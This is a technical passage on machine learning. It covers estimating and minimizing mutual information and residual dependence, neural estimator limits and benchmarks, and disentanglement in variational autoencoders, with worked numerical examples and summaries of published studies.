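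Requiring encoders to agree brings back the risk that flexible functions of unrelated observables will match on a small sample. Karakasis and Saad show that maximizing correlation over the rich class of functions defined by a Gaussian kernel makes every correlation on the training samples equal 1, whatever the data. Flexible neural networks can reach similarly spurious agreement by mapping nearly all the training pairs to zero and a few to fixed values. Adding a reconstruction term prevents this collapse, since no decoder can rebuild different images from the same code. But the networks can still give each training pair its own arbitrary code, so agreement is convincing only on pairs that weren't used in training.

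Even with more data, likelihood alone can't distinguish between shared latents that fit equally well, so identifiability theorems add assumptions about how the data arose. Kleinman and colleagues assume that Λ, U1 and U2 are independent and that each observable is an invertible function of Λ and its private latent. The Gács–Körner variable is then Λ. Karakasis and Saad present a theorem by Lyu and colleagues with nearly the same assumptions, under which a learned encoder recovers Λ up to an invertible change of coordinates. Such results identify Λ as a block, without separating factors within it such as size and shape.

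Kleinman and colleagues also tested their method on correlated private latents, which break the independence assumption. They halved the range of values that each private property could take in the second image, depending on its value in the first. The method still kept these properties out of Λ. For a colour with ten values, this leaves up to 1 bit of dependence that Λ doesn't explain, so Λ satisfies redundancy but not mediation.

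Invertibility is the more restrictive assumption for real measurements. It means each observable determines Λ exactly. If the private latents are also independent, the Gács–Körner measure, the mutual information and Wyner's measure are equal, so the choice of measure doesn't matter in the case the theorems cover. The choice does matter for noisy observables, such as the two bits that disagree 10% of the time.

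## Why neural estimates of dependence are hard to minimize

Researchers could test whether real photographs are independent given an encoder's Λ by training another network to measure the remaining dependence. But if they also train the encoder to minimize this measurement, the measurement can fall to zero while the observables stay dependent.

### Three estimators

Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution from the product of the separate ones, and samples from both are easy to get. The recorded pairs come from the joint distribution, and shuffling the X2 values among the pairs gives samples from the product. A network called the critic assigns a score T(x1, x2) to every pair. By a theorem of Donsker and Varadhan, any critic for which both averages are finite satisfies

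I(X1;X2) ≥ E_joint[T] − log₂ E_product[2^T].

The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of how many times more likely a pair is under the joint distribution than under the product. *MINE* (2018) trains a neural network to maximize the right-hand side and proposes the resulting value as an estimate of mutual information. It proposes using this estimate both to maximize mutual information and to minimize it.

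For the two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, the best critic assigns a score of 0.85 when the bits agree and −2.32 when they differ, and the bound equals the true value of 0.531 bits. A critic with less extreme scores, 0.49 and −0.74, gives a bound of 0.363 bits. A critic that scores every pair the same gives a bound of zero.

InfoNCE compares n pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) at a time. A positive critic f scores each aᵢ against its own partner and against all n candidates:

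I(X1;X2) ≥ E[(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ (f(aᵢ, bᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ f(aᵢ, bⱼ)))].

The estimate is high when the critic can pick out the true partners.

Both of these are lower bounds. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound for minimization:

I(X1;X2) ≤ E_joint[log₂ P(x2|x1)] − E_product[log₂ P(x2|x1)].

The bound equals the mutual information only if the observables are independent. For the two bits, it is 1.268 bits, more than twice the true value. If instead X1 is a standard Gaussian and X2 is X1 plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1/63, the mutual information is 3 bits and the bound is 91 bits.

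CLUB also needs the true P(x2|x1). When this is unknown, a network q(x2|x1) replaces it, and Cheng and colleagues point out that the estimate may then no longer be an upper bound. It is still an upper bound if the KL divergence from q's joint distribution to the true joint distribution is no larger than the divergence to the product of the marginals. If q predicts that the two bits agree 60% of the time instead of 90%, this condition fails and the estimate is 0.234 bits, less than half the true value. If q ignores X1, the estimate is zero however dependent the variables are. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) states that the bound holds for any q, but the 60% example contradicts this.

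### How much information a sample can certify

With batches of n pairs, an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log₂ n bits, whatever the critic or the distribution. The estimate is the average log of a ratio that divides the true partner's score by the mean of n scores. The true partner's score is one of those n, so the ratio is at most n. The limit is 8 bits for 256 pairs, and raising it to 20 bits would take batches of about a million pairs, each requiring about a trillion evaluations of the critic.

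*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on how large a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can be. Suppose a method computes a number from N ≥ 50 samples, and for every distribution this number is at most the true mutual information with probability 0.99. Then, whatever the distribution, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. Such a method can therefore certify at most about 33 nats (47 bits) from a million samples.

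Their argument for KL divergence explains why. Suppose we know P exactly but have only N samples from Q. Replace Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The divergence of P from this mixture is at most log₂ N bits. Yet with probability at least ¼, N samples from the mixture include no draw from P, and then they look like samples from Q. A lower bound that is almost always valid must also hold when the samples come from the mixture, so it can't exceed log₂ N.

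The theorem contradicts the MINE paper's claim that a polynomial number of samples is enough, which McAllester and Stratos traced to a misapplied inequality. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later derived error bounds for MINE that also account for the finite size of the network. The theorem doesn't rule out accurate estimates that rely on assumptions about the distribution or come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest an estimator without a guarantee, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other.

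Variance is another obstacle. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, assume that training has already found the best critic and that the ratio of the joint probability to the product has a finite variance. They study MINE and a close relative, NWJ, whose second term is a plain average of exponentials without the logarithm. With n samples from the product, the variance of the NWJ estimate in squared nats is at least

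(2^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true mutual information in bits. At 10 bits and 256 samples, the standard deviation is at least 2.9 bits. For MINE, the same bound holds only in the limit of large n. The reason is that a few very rare pairs dominate the average over the product, and most samples miss them. A less extreme critic can have a lower variance, but it gives a looser bound.

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips extreme ratios in that average. In their Gaussian tests, its variance was nearly a hundred times smaller than NWJ's at a similar bias, but the clipped estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. They also used images to test whether estimators respect basic properties of mutual information, and no estimator passed every test. For example, two independent copies of a problem should give twice the estimate of one. When the mutual information was large, adding the second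 copy hardly raised the estimates from MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE. Estimates from generative models doubled correctly but were poor when there was little or no mutual information.

All three limits concern large values. A residual dependence of 0.05 bits is far below the ceilings, and the variance bound is tiny at that value, so minimization is hard for a different reason.

### Pushing down a lower bound

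If an encoder maximizes a lower bound on dependence and the bound reaches 5 bits, the true value is at least 5 bits, apart from sampling error. Minimizing the bound gives no similar guarantee, because a bound of zero is compatible with any amount of dependence. The encoder can lower the estimate by removing dependence or by changing it into a form that the critic doesn't detect, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

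Suppose the critic can only multiply its inputs, so that T = c·u·v for some number c. Let u be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let v = |u|. Then u determines v, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits. But the product uv averages zero under the joint distribution, so the best choice is c = 0 and the estimate is zero. An encoder that turned a linear relation into this one would appear to have removed the dependence completely.

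Flexible critics can also fail to detect dependence. In *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019) trained one encoder for an object's pose and another for its appearance, and required the two codes to share almost no information. They used two critics with the same training objective, but only the first supplied gradients to the encoder. The first critic's estimate indicated that the codes were nearly independent, while the second's still indicated strong dependence, a problem they call overpowering.

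The generated images confirmed the second critic's estimate. When the model that relied on the first critic alone reconstructed photographs of pedestrians, a person-recognition system scored 34.8% at matching the results to the right person. The score dropped to 6.6% when the model combined one person's appearance with another's pose, because the pose code carried appearance information. Esser and colleagues then used the gap between the critics to set the weight of a penalty on the pose code's rate. The scores became 30.2% for reconstructions and 25.4% for the combined images.

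Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a similar gap in text. They trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race from an adversary, a classifier that tried to predict it. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The adversary's accuracy ended at 49.0%. A fresh classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished encoder's output for the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets the encoder had not seen in training, it reached 59.7%. Without the adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed only some of the information.

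This leak may be small when measured in bits. An accuracy of 56% on an evenly split attribute implies at least 0.010 bits of information, and 63.1%, the worst leak found with an adversary, implies at least 0.050 bits. A better classifier might recover more. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all reduced the leak, but none removed the information entirely. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same kind of leak when the classifier is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network.

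One explanation is that the adversary's loss is itself a lower bound in disguise. For an attribute Y and an encoding Λ, *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) shows that

I(Λ;Y) ≥ H(Y) − (cross-entropy loss of the classifier).

An encoder that raises the loss lowers only the right-hand side. It can even do this by swapping the codes for the two groups. A classifier that was right 90% of the time is then wrong 90% of the time, although the encoding is just as informative. *Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning* (2019) describes this problem and avoids it by using the mutual information between the true and predicted labels as the loss, because a swap doesn't change it.

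### Sampling given a continuous latent

The same theorem applies to residual dependence:

TC(X|Λ) ≥ E_joint[T(X, Λ)] − log₂ E_product[2^T(X, Λ)].

Here a sample from the product consists of a value of Λ and a separate draw of each observable from P(Xi|Λ). Shuffling a column across the whole dataset would also destroy the dependence that Λ explains, so we have to shuffle only among samples with the same value of Λ. If Λ has two equally likely values, 10,000 samples provide about 5,000 for each, but if Λ is continuous, every value occurs once and no samples can be shuffled.

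*Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling* (2020) swaps values between samples whose Λ is similar. Because Λ is not identical across these samples, part of the dependence it explains can show up as residual dependence. The problem gets worse as Λ gains dimensions. Dividing each of ten coordinates into only ten intervals gives ten billion cells for our 10,000 samples, and most samples have no close neighbour.

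*C-MI-GAN* (Mondal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020) instead writes conditional mutual information as a min–max problem and trains two networks against each other. Its estimates were better than those of existing methods on a variety of simulated data. Training an encoder to minimize such an estimate would add a third network to adversarial training that is already difficult with two.

### Subtracting large estimates

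The identity for residual dependence avoids conditional samples. For two observables it reads

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) + I(X;Λ) − I(X1;Λ) − I(X2;Λ),

and ordinary shuffling works for every term on the right. *HiMaCon* (2025), which learns concepts for robot manipulation, estimates each of the four terms with MINE and combines them this way. The drawback is that a difference of lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

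Suppose two photographs share 20 bits of information. A good latent leaves 0.05 bits of dependence between them. A poor one that contains only 18 of the shared bits, plus one private bit from each photograph, leaves 2 bits.

| Case | I(X1;X2) | I(X;Λ) | I(X1;Λ) | I(X2;Λ) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good latent, true values | 20 | 20.05 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Good latent, I(X;Λ) 1% too low | 20 | 19.85 | 20 | 20 | −0.15 |
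| Poor latent, true values | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Poor latent, InfoNCE with 256 pairs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

An error of 1% in one term can make the estimated residual negative, although the true residual cannot be. If all four terms have independent random errors of 1%, the standard deviation of the result is 0.4 bits, eight times the quantity of interest. Averaging 1,600 independent estimates would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01 bits but would not remove any bias. InfoNCE is even worse, because all four terms hit the ceiling and cancel, which makes the poor latent appear perfect.

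Mutual information can be hard to estimate even for simple distributions. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that the formula for two Gaussian variables is numerically unstable when they are strongly dependent. At a correlation of 0.999999, the mutual information is 9.5 bits, and an error of one ten-millionth in the correlation changes it by 0.07 bits, which is more than the residual of the good latent.

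The signs in the identity also matter when an encoder is trained to minimize the total. Training pushes the estimates of I(X1;Λ) and I(X2;Λ) up, which is safe with lower bounds. But it pushes the estimate of I(X;Λ) down, and if that estimate is a lower bound, the encoder can reduce it without reducing the true value, by encoding information in a form the estimator misses.

### Estimating total correlation

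With more than two observables, TC(X) takes the place of I(X1;X2) in the identity. An encoder can ignore this constant during training, but anyone who wants the actual residual has to estimate it. Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*, split it into mutual informations by adding one observable at a time:

TC(X) = I(X1;X2) + I(X1,X2;X3) + ... + I(X1,...,Xn−1;Xn).

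Alternatively, they halve the set of observables repeatedly and add up the mutual informations between the halves. They tested both methods on four Gaussian observables with a total correlation of 2.9 to 14.4 bits, using 64 samples at a time. Estimators based on MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE stayed below the true value, and the one based on CLUB stayed above it. The lower bounds were more accurate with halving, where both inputs have similar dimensions. CLUB was more accurate with one observable at a time, since its network then predicts only one variable.

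Splitting the total correlation into several terms raises the maximum that InfoNCE can estimate. With 64 samples, the estimate of each term is at most 6 bits, but three terms together can reach 18. The errors also add up, so a small total correlation among hundreds of observables would be hard to distinguish from accumulated noise.

*Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) instead uses one critic to compare real samples of all the variables with samples in which the variables are independent of each other. The method maximizes the resulting lower bound, so it avoids the problem of hidden dependence. *SΩI* (2024) estimates total correlation with diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data.

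### Benchmarks with known answers

Until recently, researchers mostly tested estimators on Gaussian data or on pairs of one-dimensional variables. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more varied benchmark with known mutual information, including long-tailed distributions and high-dimensional data in which only a few variables interact. Such benchmarks start with a simple distribution whose mutual information is known and make it more complicated by applying invertible transformations to either variable, which leave the mutual information unchanged.

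Newer estimators use either diffusion models or flow matching, a related way to transform one distribution into another. MINDE trains a diffusion model to remove noise from X1, with and without access to X2. The more X2 helps at each noise level, the higher the mutual information. *MMG* (2025), which uses the gap in denoising error directly, reports that MINDE succeeded on 87.5% of the 40 datasets in the benchmark by Czyż and colleagues. *TENDE* (2025) uses diffusion models to estimate conditional mutual information, and *FMMI* (2025) uses flow matching.

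Methods in the other group train a network once on artificial datasets with known answers, then apply it to new data. *InfoNet* (2024) trains on random mixtures of up to 20 Gaussians. *Meta-Statistical Learning* (2025) found that this approach did especially well on small samples. On kinds of distributions absent from the training data, only two classical methods began to match it, and only with more than 100 samples. *MIST* (2025) reports that its estimator is 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as neural methods that train on each dataset. It also suggests training such estimators to rank datasets correctly, since an optimizer mainly needs to know which of two encoders leaves less dependence. But a pretrained estimator doesn't adapt to the encoder, so the encoder can keep searching for dependence that the estimator misses.

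In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared the main families of estimators and found that none was best in every case. In one test, they paired images by class, so the mutual information equals the information in the class label. The table shows the estimation errors in bits for raw images of handwritten digits and for photographs that a network had compressed to 16 numbers. KSG, from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's *Estimating Mutual Information*, uses distances between neighbouring samples and no neural network. MINDE-C and MINDE-J are two versions of the diffusion method.

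| Estimator | Digits, true value 0 | Digits, true value 3.3 | Photographs, true value 0 | Photographs, true value 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 0.00 | 1.96 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MINDE-C | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| MINDE-J | unstable | unstable | 5.86 | 9.38 |

For residual dependence, the columns with a true value of zero matter most. MINE and NWJ are exact there, but their estimates are also zero when the critic fails to detect dependence, and their large errors on dependent digits suggest that this happens. MINDE-C errs in the opposite direction because its estimate is an average of squares and can't be negative, so errors in the denoising networks look like dependence. An error of 0.09 bits is more than twice the 0.040 bits that the majority vote leaves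 among the three sensors.

The same neural methods that were nearly perfect on compressed photographs failed completely on the raw ones. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), however, InfoNCE and SMILE recovered 4 bits of mutual information between two 500-dimensional variables when ten hidden variables carried all of it. The simplicity of the dependence seems to matter more than how many numbers describe each observable.

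Transforming the data can also change an estimate even when the true value stays the same. With 64-dimensional Gaussian variables, MINDE-C estimated about 144 of the true 185 bits. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to a uniform distribution, it estimated only 72. An encoder trained against such an estimator could lower the estimate by reshaping its output, without reducing the true dependence. These benchmarks use fixed distributions, so a good score on them is weak evidence that an estimator will stay accurate when an encoder is trained to minimize its estimate.

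### Which remedies help

A discrete latent solves the sampling problem, because samples with the same value of Λ can exchange observables. But each comparison can then use only the samples that share a value. With 10,000 samples and 100 values of Λ, that is about 100 samples each, so simple counting has the same upward bias as in CorEx, about 0.007 bits for two yes/no observables. This bias is tolerable, but it grows with the number of values that each observable can take. Images still require a critic, which an encoder can still exploit.

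A known encoder makes I(X;Λ), the term where a lower bound is dangerous, easier to bound from above because P(Λ|X) doesn't have to be learned. CLUB is then guaranteed to be an upper bound, though often a very loose one. A tighter alternative divides P(Λ|x) for the true x by its average over the other samples in the batch. Cheng and colleagues found that a version of this was accurate in simulations but numerically unstable when they minimized it on real data. For lower bounds, *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) shows that the critic needs to learn only the distribution of Λ, which usually has fewer dimensions than the data. An upper bound on I(X;Λ) and lower bounds on each I(Xi;Λ) together give an upper bound on residual dependence, up to the constant TC(X). Some autoencoders minimize an objective of this kind.

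Knowing the encoder doesn't help estimate P(X1|Λ) or P(X2|Λ), which depend on the unknown data distribution, so a direct estimate of the residual still needs a critic. The most useful check is to freeze the encoder, train new critics from scratch, and evaluate them on data that neither network has seen. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment shows that even a critic with the same architecture can reveal a leak. Trying several architectures makes sense because one positive result is strong evidence of dependence, whereas even negative results from all of them are weaker evidence of independence. The results must not be used to train the encoder, except indirectly, as in the penalty weight that Esser and colleagues used.

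Synthetic data can show how small a residual the whole procedure can detect. A good test would replace each of the three sensors' reports with a random, independently chosen picture of a handwritten digit, using a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails. As long as the digits are legible, the pictures have exactly the same residual dependence as the reports, which is zero given the coin and 0.040 bits given the majority vote. If a critic can't distinguish these two cases, we can't use it to show that a latent learned from real photographs leaves less than 0.040 bits.

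## Independent latents versus independent observables in autoencoders

Most research on independence in autoencoders concerns the latents, not the observables. Researchers split Λ into coordinates Λ1, ..., Λm and train the encoder to make them independent, hoping that each will represent one property of an image, such as an object's size or position. They call this disentanglement. Many methods penalize TC(Λ1, ..., Λm), the total correlation of the latents. The searches described so far instead reduce TC(X|Λ), the total correlation of the observables given the latents.

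Either quantity can be zero while the other is large. Take again three independent fair bits A, B and C, with X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C).

| Latents | TC(Λ1, Λ2) | TC(X\|Λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Λ1 = B, Λ2 = C | 0 | 1 |
| Λ1 = X1, Λ2 = X2 | 1 | 0 |
| Λ1 = A, Λ2 constant | 0 | 0 |

The latents B and C are independent and carry two bits of information about the data, but they explain none of the dependence among the observables. Latents that copy the observables explain all of it, but are as dependent on each other as the observables are. Ver Steeg notes that independent component analysis minimizes the total correlation of the latents, while CorEx minimizes the sum of that quantity and the total correlation of the observables given the latents.

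The residual dependence among the observables, TC(X|Λ), depends only on the information the latents carry jointly, so any invertible recoding of Λ leaves it unchanged. The dependence among the latents themselves, TC(Λ1, ..., Λm), depends on how that information is divided among the coordinates. Low residual dependence is therefore not evidence that any single coordinate has a meaning of its own.

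### Penalizing dependence among the latents

Training a variational autoencoder minimizes the reconstruction error D plus the rate R. With an encoder q(Λ|x), a decoder p(x|Λ) and a prior p(Λ), these are

D = E[−log₂ p(X|Λ)] and R = E[KL(q(Λ|X) ‖ p(Λ))].

The sum D + R is at least the average of −log₂ p(X), where p(X) is the probability that the model gives the data. Statisticians call log p(X) the evidence, so −(D + R) is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A popular variant, the β-VAE, minimizes D + βR with β above 1, and its latents often match recognisable properties of images.

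To explain this success, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the rate into three parts. If the prior treats the latents as independent, then

R = I(X;Λ) + TC(Λ1, ..., Λm) + Σ KL(q(Λj) ‖ p(Λj)),

where q(Λj) is the distribution of latent j over the whole dataset. The last term measures how far each latent strays from its prior. A β-VAE penalizes all three terms, so it loses information about the image as its latents become more independent. Chen and colleagues' method, β-TCVAE, applies the extra weight only to the total correlation.

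Computing that term requires the density q(Λ), which averages the encoder's output q(Λ|x) over every image x in the dataset. Estimating q(Λ) from a random batch usually gives too low a value, because q(Λ|x) is large mainly for the image that produced Λ, which the batch usually omits. Chen and colleagues keep that image in the batch and reweight the sum. Their estimate is still biased, but it requires no extra network.

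Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, add the same penalty in a method called FactorVAE, but estimate it with a classifier. The classifier tries to tell the latents of a batch of images from the same latents after shuffling each one separately across the batch. If c(Λ) is its probability that a sample is unshuffled, then

TC(Λ1, ..., Λm) ≈ E[log₂ (c(Λ) / (1 − c(Λ)))].

For a perfect classifier, c/(1 − c) equals the ratio of the two densities. The actual classifier consistently underestimated the total correlation, as classifiers used this way often do. The true value still fell throughout training, and a heavier penalty lowered it further.

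Kim and Mnih scored the methods on images with known properties. They fixed one property, let the others vary, and checked whether they could identify the fixed property from the latent that varied least. On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average score was about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for a β-VAE with a similar reconstruction error. Neither method reliably captured the objects' shape.

Chen and colleagues instead introduced the mutual information gap. For each property, they measure its mutual information with every latent, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by the property's entropy. β-TCVAE had the highest median gap, though about half its runs could still do poorly. As they varied β, lower average total correlation was associated with a larger average gap, more strongly for β-TCVAE than for the β-VAE.

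### The study by Locatello and colleagues

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested whether such gains were reliable. They trained six methods, including β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. They used the same network architecture with ten latents for every model and scored the results with six metrics.

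The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a bad penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Without labels, there was no reliable way to identify the good runs, because none of the reconstruction error, the ELBO and the estimated total correlation tracked the scores consistently.

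Locatello and colleagues also tested whether a method and penalty strength chosen on one labelled dataset would work on another. With a new seed but the same dataset and metric, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the metric changed too. Models with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that the metrics measure systematically different notions of disentanglement.

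The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent. Training penalizes dependence among values drawn from these distributions, but people usually use the means as the representation. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the drawn values but raised that of the means. For example, suppose two latents both have the mean 0.1S, where S is some property with variance 1, and each drawn value adds independent noise with variance 0.99. The drawn values have a correlation of only 0.01, but the means are identical.

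The study tests only autoencoders with penalties of this kind, mostly on synthetic images, but its theorem is more general and extends the rotation problem of factor analysis. Independent Gaussian factors with variance 1 stay independent after a rotation, though each new factor mixes the old ones. For factors with other continuous distributions, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. Locatello and colleagues prove that any two or more independent continuous factors can be recoded in infinitely many ways that keep the same joint distribution but make every new latent depend on every true factor. A decoder that first undoes the recoding produces the same images.

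Since the recoding is invertible, it also leaves TC(X|Λ) unchanged. Therefore, neither total correlation nor the sum of the two can identify the true factors without a further assumption about how the factors produce the data.

### Assumptions that identify the factors

More recent experiments also show that making latents more independent does not reliably disentangle them. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) tracked β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE during training on dSprites. The total correlation of the latents fell in all three, while the mutual information gap, a measure of disentanglement, fluctuated and sometimes declined. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), which draws on over 100,000 trained models, argues that the total correlation penalty in β-TCVAE fixes how finely the model divides the data into factors, and proposes a version that lets users tune this granularity.

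Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replace independence with the condition that small changes in different factors must move the decoded image in perpendicular directions. This condition alone doesn't determine the factors, since the position of a ball on a rectangular field can be given by x and y coordinates or by distance and angle from the centre, and both meet it. The paper therefore also assumes that every combination of factor values can occur. Distance and angle fail this assumption, because the largest distances occur only towards the corners, while x and y meet it. With these two assumptions and some technical conditions, the paper proves that the data determine the factors up to their order and a change of scale for each, even if the factors are dependent.

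They tested this on 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn noise into data. Flows trained without the right-angle condition fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the factors. Flows trained with a penalty that enforced the condition often recovered the factors nearly perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The simulated data met both assumptions, so the experiment mainly confirms the theory. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also gives conditions for recovering factors without statistical assumptions about them.

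A second experiment helps explain why ordinary autoencoders sometimes succeed. Their encoders usually add independent noise to each latent, which earlier work had shown to encourage the right-angle condition. Simon and colleagues replaced this noise with a more flexible distribution and left the rest of the β-VAE objective unchanged. One score of how closely each latent follows a single factor fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3dShapes, averaged over ten seeds, and the other four scores fell too. The objective still favoured independent latents, so that preference can't have been the main reason for the original scores.

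### How the ELBO bounds residual dependence

Ordinary autoencoder training also acts on the observables. Suppose the decoder treats them separately, so that p(x|Λ) is a product of terms p(xi|Λ). Let P be the true joint distribution of the data and the encoder's latents. The reconstruction error is then

D = Σ H(Xi|Λ) + Σ KL(P(Xi|Λ) ‖ p(Xi|Λ)),

where the KL terms are averages over Λ. By the definition of residual dependence, Σ H(Xi|Λ) = H(X|Λ) + TC(X|Λ). The rate is

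R = I(X;Λ) + KL(P(Λ) ‖ p(Λ)).

Adding the two, and using H(X|Λ) + I(X;Λ) = H(X), gives

D + R = H(X) + TC(X|Λ) + Σ KL(P(Xi|Λ) ‖ p(Xi|Λ)) + KL(P(Λ) ‖ p(Λ)).

The last two terms measure the decoder's errors in predicting each observable and the mismatch between the prior and the actual latents. Neither term can be negative, so D + R − H(X) is an upper bound on residual dependence, and training lowers this bound. But the loss may fall because the decoder or prior improves, not because residual dependence decreases. If the prior treats the latents as independent, the mismatch term includes TC(Λ1, ..., Λm), so D + R − H(X) is also an upper bound on the sum that CorEx minimizes.

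I(X;Λ) has cancelled out, so the loss doesn't limit how much information Λ carries about X. The table shows this in bits for the three noisy sensors, with the best possible decoder and a prior that matches the latent.

| Latent Λ | D | R | D + R | D + 1.5R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| True coin | 1.407 | 0.862 | 2.269 | 2.700 |
| Majority vote | 1.309 | 1 | 2.309 | 2.809 |
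| Full copy | 0 | 2.269 | 2.269 | 3.404 |

The coin and the full copy both reach the minimum, H(X) = 2.269 bits. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) shows that, with networks of unlimited capacity, models with the same ELBO can have any rate from zero to H(X). A decoder that treats the observables separately narrows this range, because only latents that leave no dependence among the observables can then reach the minimum. These latents have rates from Wyner's common information, 0.862 bits here, to 2.269 bits.

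A prior with independent latents doesn't reliably prevent the latents from copying the observables. Storing the three reports in three separate latents would add 0.731 bits to the rate, but storing them in one latent with eight values avoids this increase. With continuous data, a flexible enough encoder can transform a copy into independent latents.

A decoder that can model the dependence among observables on its own can fail in the opposite way. Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden two-valued variable and trained an autoencoder whose decoder was powerful enough to model the data without Λ. The model matched the data distribution, but its rate was almost zero. When they trained the same model to have the true rate, 0.72 bits, it also recovered the two hidden groups. With separate decoders, a latent that carried no information would leave all of TC(X) in the loss.

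The β-VAE does charge for information. Since R is at least I(X;Λ), its loss satisfies

D + βR ≥ H(X) + TC(X|Λ) + (β − 1) I(X;Λ).

With a flexible prior, this is the earlier objective, residual dependence plus a weighted rate, with a weight of β − 1. In the table, β = 1.5 is enough for the objective to favour the coin over the copy.

If the decoder can model all the dependence, the term TC(X|Λ) drops out, and an empty latent is best for every β above 1. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) proves such a collapse for linear Gaussian autoencoders whose decoder noise can be correlated across observables. In simulations with 100 observables and ten latents, the encoder's information about the true factors vanished once β exceeded 1. Adding a penalty on squared reconstruction error counteracted this. An empty code has a total correlation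 of zero, which is why Kim and Mnih call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement.

### CorEx as an autoencoder

Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, arrived at the same link from CorEx. They maximize

TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) − TC(Λ1, ..., Λm)

with neural networks, which removes the original algorithm's restriction to discrete or Gaussian variables. If the encoder draws each latent separately, this objective equals Σ I(Xi;Λ) − Σ I(X;Λj). A decoder network gives a lower bound on each I(Xi;Λ), and a prior gives an upper bound on each I(X;Λj). Together they give

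TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) − TC(Λ1, ..., Λm) ≥ Σ H(Xi) − (D + R).

The entropies on the right depend only on the data, so maximizing this bound is the same as training an ordinary variational autoencoder. Gao and colleagues note that reducing TC(X|Λ) alone would allow the latents to copy the data, so they rely on the penalty on dependent latents to prevent this. The penalty works only if each latent's capacity is also limited, as with the eight-valued latent.

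They first trained a two-layer model on handwritten digits, with 64 continuous latents below one latent with ten values. The top latent sorted the digits with 85% accuracy, although the model was trained without labels. Two of the lower latents controlled the width and rotation of the digits.

Their second method, AnchorVAE, reduces the penalty on the rate for chosen latents. On celebrity photographs, they halved the penalty for five of 2,048 latents. These five became the most informative and controlled skin colour, the direction of the face, smiling, hair and lighting. In an ordinary autoencoder, the two most informative latents mixed such properties, for example skin colour with hair. Gao and colleagues also generated more realistic and varied faces by drawing each latent from its actual distribution instead of the prior.

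Gao and colleagues judged the faces by eye, and none of these results measures how much residual dependence remained. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues also applies here, so the objective alone can't explain why a latent should control only lighting.

### Choosing the observables

The bound applies to whatever the decoder treats separately, which for images usually means single pixels. But neighbouring pixels share edges and textures that a small latent can't fully describe. *Training VAEs Under Structured Residuals* (2018) found strong patterns across pixels in the differences between images and their reconstructions, with highly correlated errors in the red, green and blue channels. *Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks* (2018) argues that the assumption of uncorrelated errors is flawed and leads to overly smooth predictions.

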